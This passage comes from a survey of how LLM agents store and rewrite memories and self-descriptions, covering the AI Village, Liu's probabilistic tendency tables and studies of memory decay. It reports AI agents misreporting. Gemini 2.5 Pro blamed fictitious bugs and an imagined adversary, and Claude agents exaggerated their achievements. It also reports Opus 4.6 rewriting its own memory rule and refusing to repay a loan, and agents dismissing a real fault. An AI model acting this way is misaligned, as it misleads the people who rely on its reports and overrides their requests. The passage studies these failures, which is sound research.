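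The available counts only weakly support that hypothesis. In one of the runs with the lowest water charge, the ruthless agents gained a net nine boundaries, but the net gain in boundaries that protect others was only one. Mire, a character who started with no boundaries, added five, only one of which protected anyone else.

Those categories are uncertain too. A program assigns them by looking for key phrases, and one person overrode some of its decisions. One of the phrases, "fantasy market", is so specific that it probably came from the agents' own texts, so the program may work less well on new data. The count of 27 comes from a separate review the researchers did after seeing the results, and nobody has repeated it independently. They don't report how many agents wrote the 27 lines, and a few survivors who revised repeatedly, as Hale did, could account for many of them.

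Deaths also affect the comparison between water charges. The researchers expected scarcity to erode moral boundaries, but in the first set of runs, nine of the 25 agents changed their boundaries at the lowest charge and only four did at each of the two higher ones. The net change was an increase at all three charges. Three agents survived to the end at the lowest charge and none did at the others, so agents in the harsher runs probably had less time to reflect.

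The lowest charge is also not a true condition of plenty. It takes 25 units per tick from the whole group, less than the 37 that the device supplies, although movement and hazards take extra. But every agent in every run, even one with plenty to drink, reads in its instructions that there is deliberately not enough water for everyone.

### What the reflection threshold changed

In a separate experiment, Ng and colleagues varied the threshold. They ran one 40-tick simulation at each of three settings, with a charge of 2 units of water.

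| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile | Average tick of first revision | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 | 10 |

One would expect this pattern from arithmetic alone. To reach 150 within 40 ticks, an agent must record memories worth an average of 3.75 points per tick, but reaching 40 takes only one point per tick. The numbers are also very small. The last average comes from a single agent's revision. If the threshold made no difference, a gap as wide as five against one would occur in about a fifth of such comparisons, even if the agents are treated as independent.

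The experiment suggests that a developer can slow self-revision by changing one number, but it can't show whether the slower revisions are better. The ruthless agents gained a net two boundaries protecting others at thresholds of 40 and 80 and none at 150, but only eight of the 75 profiles were revised, which leaves little to compare. As intended, the software saved 452 profiles on a fixed schedule, whether or not the agents had revised them. In the pilot it often missed these scheduled records, so the timing of revisions in the two studies isn't directly comparable.

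### Storing tendencies as probabilities

All of these profiles are text, and editing one may not change how the agent acts. Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, argues that a self should not be stored as text. In Liu's view, an agent like Reflexion can "summarize a lesson" but cannot "change who it is", because a written lesson does not change the agent's underlying tendencies.

Liu's alternative, published in September 2026, represents those tendencies as probabilities. The agent is always in one of four states: calm, alert, impulsive or pessimistic. A table, the transition matrix, gives the probability of moving from each state to each of the others or staying put. After every action the agent reflects in words, and a language model translates the reflection into changes to the table:

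P(t+1) = Normalize( P(t) + η Δ(R(t)) )

P(t) is the table at step t, R(t) is the reflection, Δ turns the reflection into increases and decreases, and η is a small number that limits the size of each change. *Normalize* rescales each row so that its probabilities add up to 1 again.

Suppose an alert agent has a 70% chance of staying alert and a 10% chance of moving to each of the other states. It reflects that it should relax more, which Δ translates into +1 for the move from alert to calm. With η at 0.05, that entry rises from 0.10 to 0.15, so the row adds up to 1.05. Rescaling the row gives the agent about a 14% chance of becoming calm and a 67% chance of staying alert. One reflection has little effect, but many in the same direction would make the agent calm most of the time.

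Liu first tested a simplified version with no language model. Instead of writing a reflection, the program calculated how well the behaviour associated with the current state fitted the agent's needs, which drifted randomly and differently for each agent. A good fit made that state more likely in future. Liu ran groups of five identical agents for 600 steps, 30 times over. On average, each group settled into 2.8 different dominant states. Predictability, measured from 0 (every next state is equally likely) to 1 (the next state is certain), rose from 0.25 to 0.84. In comparison groups, where the program calculated the fit but never used it, predictability stayed at 0.25 and the agents' tables remained identical.

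In a further test, Liu made each agent's dominant state a bad fit after 300 steps. All 150 agents switched to another state, with a median delay of 152 steps. So the mechanism can undo an established tendency as well as create one.

Liu's comparison groups don't test the claim about written lessons, although Liu presents them as a version of Reflexion. A Reflexion agent rereads its reflections, but nothing in these groups reads the stored signal, so the agents' tables couldn't have changed, no matter what the signal contained. The experiment shows that agents become different from one another when a program reinforces different states in each, which follows fairly directly from the equations.

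Liu then used a language model, DeepSeek-Chat, to speak for the agents. The software gave the model each agent's dominant state, three personality scores, the group's average scores and a history of changes, and asked it to describe itself as that agent. Answers from different agents shared less vocabulary when the agents had developed separate tendencies (an overlap of 0.27, against 0.39 in the comparison groups). But different answers were to be expected, because the model was describing profiles supplied by the software, and the numbers in them differed for each agent.

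The model also played the agents in a group discussion about whether to leave for a richer but riskier area. Afterwards, each agent named the one it agreed with least. Across six repetitions, the most-named agent received an average of 77% of the possible votes, versus 33% in the comparison groups. In the run that Liu describes in detail, all five agents named the impulsive one, so it must have named itself. That run had three rounds of discussion and its comparison had only two, which may have given disagreements more time to develop.

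Even in the full design, the table doesn't alter the language model's weights. The software draws a state from the table and names it in the prompt, so the tendency still reaches the model as text. Unlike a soul file, which leaves the model to judge how often each tendency applies, the table lets the software set that frequency. Liu identifies translating written reflections into changes to the table as the main technical risk, and none of the experiments includes that step. Testing it would require comparing two agents that write reflections on their own actions, one that uses them to update its table and one that only rereads them.

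## False beliefs about one's own abilities and surroundings

An agent's belief that a button is broken is easier to check than Hale's belief that he is capable of self-deception, because a person can click the button. The AI Village, a public experiment run by the charity AI Digest since April 2025, provides examples of such beliefs, along with recordings of what the agents did. The organisers put models from several companies into a group chat, give each one its own computer with internet access, and set them open-ended goals such as raising money or selling T-shirts. The number of agents grew from four at the start to 27 by August 2026.

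### How memory works in the AI Village

*How the AI Village works* (Binksmith) describes the prompt that an agent receives at every step. It contains the organisers' instructions, the agent's memory, and recent events, including chat messages and the agent's latest actions. The agent writes its memory in plain text. After about 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write down what to keep, adds this note to the end of the memory, clears the rest of the context, and starts a new session.

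When the memory gets too long, the agent has to shorten it, but the software limits how much it can cut. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro tested this limit by trying to cut its memory from about 13,500 characters to 4,000. The software rejected the new version because it was shorter than 7,500 characters.

This design has no importance ratings and no retrieval step, so every stored sentence is in the prompt at every step. The software doesn't link these sentences to evidence. An agent can ask another model to search the old transcripts, but only if it thinks to. Kozobarich, who follows the project from outside, writes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that agents often catch a false memory within a session by checking their action logs. After several rounds of summarising, however, the stored memory contains only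 the conclusion.

All the agents have nearly the same tools and memory rules, so the models can be roughly compared. The Gemini agents kept making the same mistakes, so they get two extra instructions: they must look up a button's coordinates before clicking it, and they must never use more than one tool in a response.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its computer

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the Village on April 24, 2025. That summer it competed with three other agents to make the most profit from an online shop. It reported that the "Publish" button didn't respond, that it couldn't reach its files, and that its terminal, browser and email had failed one after another. In July it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI" on the web.

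AI Digest's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* combines the agent's account of these weeks with corrections from the organisers, who write that most of the bugs were Gemini's mistakes. It clicked in the wrong places and filled in forms incorrectly, then blamed the system. It had also emailed their help desk and ignored the reply.

The day after the plea, two organisers told Gemini that it was misclicking and restarted its computer. Gemini soon put a T-shirt on sale and finished with four sales, but it kept blaming the system over the following months. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz) describes a week in which Gemini led other agents in "documenting" 26 bugs. Another time, it tried to click a chat icon that didn't exist and the calculator opened instead, which became the "chat-to-calculator bug".

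In December 2025, Binksmith told the agents that most of their problems were user error. Gemini accepted this and recorded the event in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation". It called its list of named failures "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". But within weeks it was reporting "game-breaking bugs" in a chess tournament, and it quit when the staff suggested workarounds.

In 2026 Gemini began to describe bugs as attacks. In May it reported a "Filesystem Write Revocation attack", which AI Digest says was almost certainly an ordinary disk problem. Gemini then wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto". AI Village's *Saving Gemini* quotes Gemini's claim to have "irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system".

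This time the organisers asked the other agents to help. On June 22, 2026, they put them all in one chat room and let them take control of Gemini's computer on request. Several agents told Gemini that it might be wrong, and one suggested that it play a game instead. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes how the agents persuaded Gemini to leave its firewall alone and first try fetching a web page with a simple command and simulating the installation of a program. Both worked. Another agent explained that the blocked connections Gemini had noticed were normal for a firewall. Gemini wrote that the tests "conclusively" disproved its theory, which it formally retracted.

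The organisers say this took nine minutes, although the times in AI Digest's summary suggest that it took more than an hour. The correction was in Gemini's memory at the end of the day and a week later. Gemini went back to working on its assigned goals and no longer blamed the adversary, but as the organisers put it, "everything is now a bug", and Gemini still blamed its computer for its own misclicks.

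AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile that a Claude model summarised, reports that the retraction "didn't hold for long". It doesn't specify whether Gemini believed in the adversary again or only went back to blaming the system. In November 2026, Gemini reported that a website's search and filters were "completely broken", then admitted that its testing had been flawed. It also announced twice that all its code repositories had vanished, when it had misread a list.

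The organisers stated the December correction, while Gemini reached the June one by running its own tests. Gemini wrote both into its memory, but neither stopped it from blaming its tools. The accounts don't date each relapse, so they don't show whether the tests had a more lasting effect than the organisers' statement.

### How a misclick becomes evidence

Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, suspects that Gemini's memory kept the pattern going. During the shop competition, it stored one interface error after another, which led it to expect that the next misclick would also be a bug. The suspected loop has five steps:

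1. Gemini clicks beside a button and nothing happens, just as if the button were broken.
2. It blames the button.
3. At the end of the session, it writes in its memory that the button is broken. The software then clears the screenshots and the coordinates of the click from its context.
4. The sentence is in the prompt when Gemini misses another button.
5. Gemini takes the new failure as confirmation and adds a second entry.

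The last step is wrong because an agent with poor aim would see the same failure whether or not its computer had a bug. So the second failure is hardly evidence for either explanation, but in the memory it looks like an independent report.

A standard model from probability theory, Pólya's urn, shows how much the order of events can matter in such a loop. Suppose a memory starts with one entry that blames the system and one that blames a misclick. At each new failure, the chance that the agent blames the system equals the share of entries that already do:

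P(blame the system) = s / (s + m)

Here s and m are the numbers of entries of each kind. If the agent blames the system for the first failure, the chance that it will do so again rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second time to 3/4. The share of entries blaming the system eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Identical agents would therefore end up with very different beliefs, mostly because of their first few entries. A model already inclined to blame the system could start with nine such entries and one of the other kind, and the share would then settle above one half 99.8% of the time. Gemini's memory isn't a tally, so these numbers only illustrate the idea.

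Gemini also counted successes as support for its theory. On June 22, when a web search for firewall tools worked, it concluded that it had "bypassed the network blockade" and that the adversary's filter must depend on keywords. An agent that reasons this way can't learn from ordinary work that its theory is wrong, since both failures and successes fit the theory. The two tests may have been more persuasive because the other agents had proposed them as tests of the blockade before Gemini saw the results.

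A stored falsehood can override what a model works out for itself. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) gives an example from school mathematics, in which an agent's memory had linked the word "Tuesday" to doubling. On a new problem, the agent recognised that the right answer was 61 but still doubled it to 122. Dixit and colleagues use the term "memory confabulation" for false beliefs that an agent stores and acts on despite evidence against them. They distinguish it from hallucination, which is usually an error in a single output.

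Such a loop doesn't have to make an error grow. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that later maintenance can also remove the entries an error produced. An agent can also store its uncertainty. The system in *Belief Memory* (2026) keeps several candidate conclusions with their probabilities, so an agent could store both "the button is broken" and "I missed it" and have both in its prompt the next time.

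### Memory or temperament

The rival explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro tends to blame its tools whether or not it has a memory. According to Tekofsky, OpenAI's agents under the same arrangement abandoned their goals to work on spreadsheets, Claude agents exaggerated their achievements, and Gemini agents assumed that working systems were broken. The memory rules alone therefore can't explain Gemini's beliefs.

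Later Gemini models showed weaker or different versions of the pattern. Kozobarich and Horwitz found that Gemini 3 Pro also described the Village as an adversary resisting it, though Tekofsky writes that the model persisted through setbacks without expressing distress. According to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, that model once declared an emergency over an alarming change to some code, but then took the blame.

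Gemini has also catastrophised outside the Village. Engadget's article *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* quotes a response in which the model called itself a disgrace to its profession, its species and "all universes". This supports the idea that Gemini has a dramatic temperament. But the model blamed itself in that response, so temperament alone doesn't explain why the agent in the Village blamed its computer.

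Gemini may have seen an attack where other agents quickly saw a mistake partly because it was the one acting. People tend to attribute their own failures to circumstances and other people's failures to character, and *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) reports a similar discrepancy in language models. But every agent in the Village is the actor on its own computer, so the effect can't explain why Gemini stood out. A simpler reason is Gemini's poor aim, because an agent that often misses has more failures to explain.

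Some evidence favours the memory account. Kozobarich and Horwitz observed that Claude agents, which usually trusted their surroundings, began to doubt their own computers after reading Gemini's confident bug reports, and some stopped attempting tasks. If text in the chat can do this to a model without Gemini's temperament, text in memory could plausibly do it to Gemini. Also, after Gemini corrected its memory, its theory of an adversary disappeared for at least a week, although it kept blaming bugs. Most likely, the habit of blaming bugs came from the model itself and the elaborate story about an adversary came from its memory.

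The Village can't settle the question because it has one copy of each model, with one memory. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same pattern. A fuller experiment would also give Gemini's memory to another model:

| Model | Memory | If memory is the cause | If temperament is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its own | Blames its tools | Blames its tools |
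| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Empty | Seldom blames them at first | Blames its tools |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini's, with the name changed | Blames its tools | Seldom blames them |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Its own | Seldom blames them | Seldom blames them |

Each row needs several copies working on the same tasks. In the urn model, copies that start with empty memories diverge, whereas a fixed temperament would make them behave alike. The researchers could check each reported bug by comparing the click's coordinates with the button's position. Such a study could start from the records AI Digest has released to researchers, which include more than 1,427 hours of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

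### When the software really is at fault

Some of Gemini's complaints were justified. The organisers acknowledge that its terminal software had a fault during the shop competition, and the November 2026 profile describes Gemini's difficulties with text input and the browser as real. An agent that blamed itself for every failure would therefore sometimes be wrong too.

Other agents have dismissed a genuine fault as a false claim. Kozobarich describes a game in which the agents voted out suspected saboteurs. They voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day, an organiser explained that the failure had been real, but the agents let their decision stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

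Douglas's *My AI was lying to itself about remembering things*, a single developer's account of his own system, describes an agent that made the opposite mistake from Gemini's. The agent, Alpha, was supposed to contribute to open-source software, but it used up its 80 actions in every session and produced almost nothing. It blamed its own working habits, noting a "clear failure pattern", and wrote itself rules, up to 37 at a time, which it then broke.

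Douglas traced the trouble to the software. Whenever the conversation passed 100,000 characters, the software deleted all but the 20 most recent messages and inserted a notice that the earlier material was now in the agent's stored observations. The notice was false, because the software wrote observations only when the agent "slept" at the end of a session. The deletion happened four or five times per session, and each time Alpha began investigating the same files again with a false description of its own memory in its prompt.

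The observations that Alpha did get were poor because the model that wrote them received only the first 8,000 characters of Alpha's commentary and none of its tool results. Entries such as "Investigated cherry-studio codebase" recorded an activity but no findings. Douglas replaced the false notice with a one-line record of each deleted message, and let the consolidating model inspect the files that Alpha had changed. He reports an encouraging first sign but no before-and-after measurements, so it isn't clear how much of Alpha's failure the faults explain.

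### Beliefs about being hacked, tested or simulated

An agent can draw a false conclusion from a real attack. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, floomf2653 uses the Village's recordings to reconstruct a case from August 2026. Someone broke into Claude Opus 4.6's account on a prediction market and sent away most of the play money it had borrowed. Over the next few hours, users urged Claude to repay the loan. Another agent, GLM-5.2, described their messages as a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign".

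According to floomf2653, Opus 4.6 then rewrote an instruction in its memory about ignoring spam to cover "ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". The model had been looking for ways to repay the loan, but the next day it said it wouldn't repay it even if someone gave it the full amount. The viewer believes the new line contributed to the refusal. The order of events is consistent with this but doesn't rule out other reasons.

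On the same day, Claude Opus 4.5 found messages in its account that asked for the money to go to the lender. It didn't remember sending them, and they contradicted the story of a pressure campaign, so it concluded that someone had impersonated it. The recordings show that it had sent the messages itself while passing on a user's request. The break-in did happen, but GLM-5.2 accepted the false claim of impersonation because it fitted the pattern it was looking for.

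Agents also form beliefs about what kind of world they are in. According to Tekofsky, some agents in early 2025 occasionally mistook themselves for humans and planned to attend events in person. By the end of the year, they more often assumed that they were in training or being evaluated. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning included "It's Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation".

It had the date right, but the Village isn't a simulation. The agents' emails reach real people, some of whom complained about spam. The agents' belief that they are being tested is closer to the truth, since the organisers set the goals and study the results. But *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* notes that nobody rewards or selects the agents for their success, so the Village doesn't train them.

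It is less clear whether Gemini 3 Pro stored the belief. Tekofsky quotes its reasoning, and Kozobarich and Horwitz describe its conviction that it was living in a "simulated 2025", but neither account quotes a memory entry that says so. Kozobarich and Horwitz also suspect that a smaller model rewrites the reasoning before viewers see it, so the quoted words may not be Gemini's own. They think the belief is related to the model's reluctance to accept that time has passed since its training data ended. If so, the model could form the same belief in every session, whatever its memory contained.

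Gemini 3 Pro stored a distorted account of a correction. After Binksmith told the agents that they were mistaking their own errors for bugs, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer couldn't. The agent then correctly recorded in its memory that the bugs weren't real, but it credited this finding to its own testing and didn't mention Binksmith.

A simulation is harder to disprove than a bug or a blocked network. Two simple tests convinced Gemini 2.5 Pro that nobody was blocking its network, but a simulated world could include a working network and replies from simulated people.

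## What repeated rewriting does to distilled memory

The false beliefs in the AI Village mostly began with mistakes about what had happened. But a memory can also go wrong when every record behind it is correct, because the model may drop or distort something each time it updates the memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. In their clearest experiments, the model learned from correct solutions, so errors in the records couldn't explain errors in the memory.

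### One set of records, several schedules

The most controlled tests use puzzles modelled on ARC-AGI, in which a solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Each puzzle combines one of six ways of picking out objects, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, with one of seven changes, such as recolouring them. The model writes a short program that applies the rule, and software runs the program on test grids. The researchers know which of the six ways of picking out objects each puzzle uses, so they can see when a model merges lessons that don't belong together.

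In these tests and others, the researchers varied how the records reached the model. In the one-pass condition, the model read the whole pool and wrote the memory once. In the grouped condition, it did this separately for each type of task, and the software joined the results. In the streaming condition, the records arrived one or a few at a time and the model updated its memory after each batch, as an agent at work would have to. In ALFWorld, streaming scored 17 to 38 percentage points below a single pass over the same pool of successful attempts. Grouping did better than mixing the task types.

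In another experiment, the model's memory had one store for raw records, each a puzzle with its solution, and another for lessons. At each step the model could retain a record, delete an entry, or consolidate records into a lesson. Under a rule called Force, it had to consolidate every time, and no raw records survived between rounds. Under Auto, consolidation was optional, and the model kept many raw records and wrote few lessons. When the researchers then let the solver read only the lessons, accuracy fell back to the level without memory. When it could read only the raw records, it kept nearly all of the accuracy gained from memory.

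Auto generally solved more puzzles than Force over 400 steps, but the results were less clear in a ten-run repeat. Auto scored higher when the model updated after every puzzle (49.0% against 43.2%) but lower when it updated after every eight (39.8% against 47.8%). Letting the model choose when to consolidate evidently did not guarantee a better memory.

### An early gain and a later loss

Rewritten memories often helped at first. In WebShop, a method called Agent Workflow Memory, which turns successful attempts into reusable procedures, had a success rate of 64% after eight examples but 20% after 128, the same as with no memory. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated laboratory tasks, scores peaked around the twentieth update and had fallen by the hundredth, sometimes below the level without memory.

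A good starting memory didn't prevent the decline. GPT-5.4 distilled 768 successful ALFWorld attempts into ten entries, and a mid-sized model using them completed 41 of 48 tasks. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, then rewrote the memory 200 times using additional successful attempts. With the final version, the mid-sized model completed 22 tasks, only three more than with no memory. That version had 38 entries, 21 of which opened with advice to light up objects with a desk lamp, which matters in only eight of the 48 tasks. However, it's unclear how much of the decline came from repeated rewriting and how much from using a weak model to do it.

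In the best-known result, GPT-5.4 first solved 19 of the grid puzzles without memory. It then went through the same puzzles repeatedly, updating its memory after each one with access to the correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved 10 of the 19 (52.6%). The abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but in the results that is roughly the share it solved. With a memory written from all the solutions at once, it solved 18, even after 50 rounds of refreshing.

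After ten passes over 19 puzzles, one such memory contained a single entry, an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. The researchers tested it on a new puzzle whose rule was to erase everything of one colour. GPT-5.4 followed the entry, produced an empty grid, and failed all ten test grids, though it passed all ten without memory.

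When Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeated the 19-puzzle experiment ten times, the one-pass memory averaged 70.0% and the streamed memory 55.8%, a gap of 14 points compared with 42 in the first run. The perfect score without memory was probably also partly luck. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory on a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which it had solved in at least half of ten runs. If it could always solve the original 19, that average would have been at least 79%.

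| GPT-5.4 on 33 puzzles, ten runs | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one pass of updates | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 |

The way the researchers chose the puzzles raises the figure in the first row, but it doesn't explain the fall of nearly 17 points between the first and tenth passes. The last column shows that after one pass, GPT-5.4 never solved 11 of the puzzles, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The early memory made some puzzles easier but left GPT-5.4 unable to solve others. Further rewriting reduced the benefit, and by the tenth pass the success rate on the puzzles it could still solve was about 64%.

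### Agents in charge of their own memory

The researchers tested whether a strong agent would manage better if it could organise its memory as it liked. They let OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, inspect, revise and delete its notes freely, and ran it with four models at their highest reasoning settings on 50 puzzles each.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
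| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models ended below their best score, but only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended below where they started. Claude Sonnet 5 still solved four more puzzles than it had at the start. The best of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, so some decline from it is expected even if the memory stays equally good. GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle above its score without memory. The 11-puzzle drops of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to explain by luck.

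The same caution applies to a comparison of seven published memory systems, each of which declined from its peak in at least one setting. Long prompts don't seem to be the cause, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points. Better instructions helped only partly, with an automatic prompt search raising the score with a streamed memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt included an instruction to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint.

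*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, attributes this harm to the amount of rewriting rather than to any single bad update, but some of the detailed cases suggest that single updates matter too. In one ALFWorld run, GPT-5-nano merged 50 entries into one in a single step, which led the three solvers to complete 6 to 13 fewer of their 48 tasks. In WebShop, an entry about looking through further pages of results led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying anything, and deleting that entry raised the success rate.

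### How the lessons go wrong

Some faulty entries result from *misgrouping*, in which the model merges records that don't share a rule. GPT-5.4 had to write a lesson from a puzzle about keeping only the objects inside a frame. Its entry also told the solver to find an object outside the frame with the same shape as one inside, then use its colour to mark the centre of the one inside. Those steps came from other puzzle families, and no puzzle combined them this way. Under Auto, the model kept examples of all six families, but only after seeing 568 puzzles. It could evidently tell the families apart given time, but forced updates came before it had enough examples.

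Other entries *lose the conditions under which they apply*. *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang's summary of the study, gives the example of a ScienceWorld lesson that a lighter, a fire or an oven may be needed to change a substance's state. That advice is good for boiling water but bad for freezing it. In a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, a memory built jointly from all the tasks so far scored 203 points lower than memories built separately for each task. A model acting as judge labelled entries overgeneral about five times as often in the joint memory as in the separate ones.

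*Overfitting* is the opposite error, in which a lesson fits the examples too closely. When the researchers repeatedly gave a model puzzles from one family, it still solved exact repeats but failed simple variations. In ALFWorld, ACE wrote an entry with this flaw that was meant to cover all tasks about examining an object under a lamp. The entry ended with an instruction to take the vase from the desk, which doesn't help when the object is a CD on a shelf.

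Zhang's own example of overfitting seems to show a loss of detail instead. GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory 50 times while working on one puzzle about the largest object. The first version included the phrase "max size", but in the fiftieth the instruction was to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute". Repeated rewriting had made the rule more abstract and removed the one fact the solver needed, which was that the attribute was size.

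When the records include failures, a model can also mistake an error for a rule. In a run of 200 puzzles, GPT-5.4 read its own failed programs along with the successful ones. Several of the failed programs had a bug that erased the leftmost cell of a row. Two of the five memory entries left at the end described how to straighten letter-like shapes by shifting their strokes, although no puzzle involved this. The researchers traced the invented rule to the bug.

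Zhang attributes the decline to repeated sampling. Each update produces plausible text based partly on the previous text, and the least predictable details are the most likely to disappear. Over many updates, the memory drifts towards the kind of lesson the model is most likely to write. This explanation fits the change from "max size" to an unnamed attribute. It also fits the stability of the one-pass memory over 50 refreshes, if the model could correct the text against the full set of solutions each time.

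### Which part of an update does the damage

A streamed update can lose information because the model leaves something out when it first turns a record into a lesson, because earlier lessons bias how it interprets the new record, or because it damages old entries by editing them. To separate these causes, Zhang, Lin and colleagues streamed the same puzzles in the same order under different restrictions. GPT-5.4 had to update its memory after every puzzle, and the table gives its accuracy after 400 steps. Without memory it averaged 38.6%.

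| What the model may do | Accuracy | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% | The usual method, with every source of error present |
| Only add entries, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% | Compared with the row above, the effect of editing old entries |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% | Compared with only adding, the effect of pruning |
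| Only add entries, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% | Compared with adding while they are visible, the influence of old lessons on new ones |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% | Compared with the row above, the loss when a record first becomes a lesson |

Deleting entries and hiding them are separate changes to the add-only version, so the rows are not a cumulative series of fixes.

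In the table, hiding the earlier entries gains 20 points, allowing deletion gains 14, and banning editing gains only 6.8, which equals the standard deviation of the usual method over ten runs. These results don't support the paper's description of editing in place as the most damaging single step. The three middle rows have no margins of error, so even their order is somewhat uncertain.

Hiding old entries doesn't always help either. When the model updated its memory after every eight puzzles, it did slightly worse with the entries hidden than with them visible (56% against 58% after 200 steps). Because it couldn't see its earlier entries, it wrote almost five times as many, and the memory eventually outgrew the context window. Earlier lessons seem to do the most harm when updates are frequent, because an error then has more chances to influence later entries.

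The last comparison may exaggerate how much a first summary loses, because the 76.6% came from records that contained the solution as program code. With raw records in ordinary language, accuracy was 70.4%, about the same as with lessons that the model wrote once and never edited. The remaining gap might therefore exist more because code is useful than because the model summarised badly.

A log of past attempts also worked well in ALFWorld. Over four repeats with GPT-5.4-mini, the agent completed 52% of tasks without memory, 91% with the log, 75% with ACE and 69% with Agent Workflow Memory. Results in AppWorld were mixed. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE reached 74% and no version of the log exceeded 70%. In these tests, a model summarised each attempt before it went into the log. The results therefore compare separate summaries of single attempts with lessons that a model has merged across attempts,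 and they aren't evidence against summarising itself.

### Studies in which consolidation helps

Several studies report clear benefits from distilled memory. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) had a model write up to three lessons from each past attempt, without revising or deleting them. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score rose from 79.5 without memory to 87.0 with these lessons. ExpeL, which revises its rules, reached 80.3 from the same attempts. The two methods differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the puzzle experiment, in which lessons the model wrote once held up better than ones it kept editing.

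Lee and colleagues also reran the agent without memory on tasks it had usually solved, a control missing from the 19-puzzle experiment. The agent failed 9.7% of these tasks without memory and 6.5% with the write-once lessons. Some failures on previously solved tasks are therefore ordinary variation, and a distilled memory can reduce such failures.

Even sequential editing can help. In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with written instructions for working with spreadsheets. An agent using them passed 48.3% of the test tasks. Editing the instructions after each recorded failure raised this to 61.8%, while proposing all the changes independently and then merging them raised it to 65.8% instead. With a smaller model, the two approaches scored about the same.

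Easier conditions may explain why sequential editing led to improvement here, despite the results on puzzles. All the records concerned spreadsheets, so edits were less likely to merge unrelated lessons. The model that diagnosed each failure could compare the output with the correct answer and test a fix, and the system discarded failures it couldn't explain. Ni and colleagues also used only 200 practice problems, so the editing may have stopped before any decline began.

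Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memory as Continuously Evolving Connectivity*, let a model rewrite its skills repeatedly but tested each version. Their system groups similar attempts, writes a skill for each group, and then reruns the original tasks with that skill. It scores the result as

score = (success rate / log of the skill's length) × (1 − change since the last version)

The model rewrites low-scoring skills until the score stops improving. Without this stage, success on one set of web-navigation tasks fell from 8.1% to 3.2%. The test checks rewrites against a fixed standard, which a streamed memory lacks, but a skill could still overfit the tasks used to score it. Fang and colleagues ran the process offline and didn't test how often an agent should consolidate its memory.

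Hippocam is the closest of these systems to an autobiography, because it repeatedly condenses an agent's first-person history. When Zeng and colleagues removed the stage that merges older history, accuracy in the test with 50 tools fell from 78.7% to 65.7%. But the reduced system discarded old material when it ran out of space, so the comparison shows only that merging is better than discarding, and doesn't test whether it is better than keeping everything. In ALFWorld, the agent succeeded slightly more often without the merging stage (100% against 97.8%), though it needed more actions. Hippocam's merging also differs from the harmful rewriting in the puzzle experiment, because the agent can reopen the original messages.

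### From lessons about tasks to beliefs about oneself

All of these experiments tested lessons about tasks, so applying their results to self-models is an inference. The inference is most plausible for an agent that rewrites a saved description of itself without checking the log, as agents in the AI Village do when their memory gets too long. A model that drops "largest" from a rule about objects could also drop "with empty inputs" from a statement about its own faults.

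Losing the conditions attached to a belief may be more dangerous when the belief is about the self. A puzzle rule that doesn't name the attribute to maximise is visibly incomplete, but "I am careless" sounds complete without saying when. It is also harder to refute, because no single result shows whether an agent is careless, whereas a wrong puzzle rule leads to a wrong grid. If a model can mistake a bug in its own programs for a deliberate rule, an agent reviewing its conduct could mistake a recurring error for a preference or a principle.

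Misgrouping could take a different form in a self-model, where all the records concern the same agent but its failures may have different causes, as the three crashes in the coding example did. A model that has to produce a lesson after each failure could easily treat these failures as one fault.

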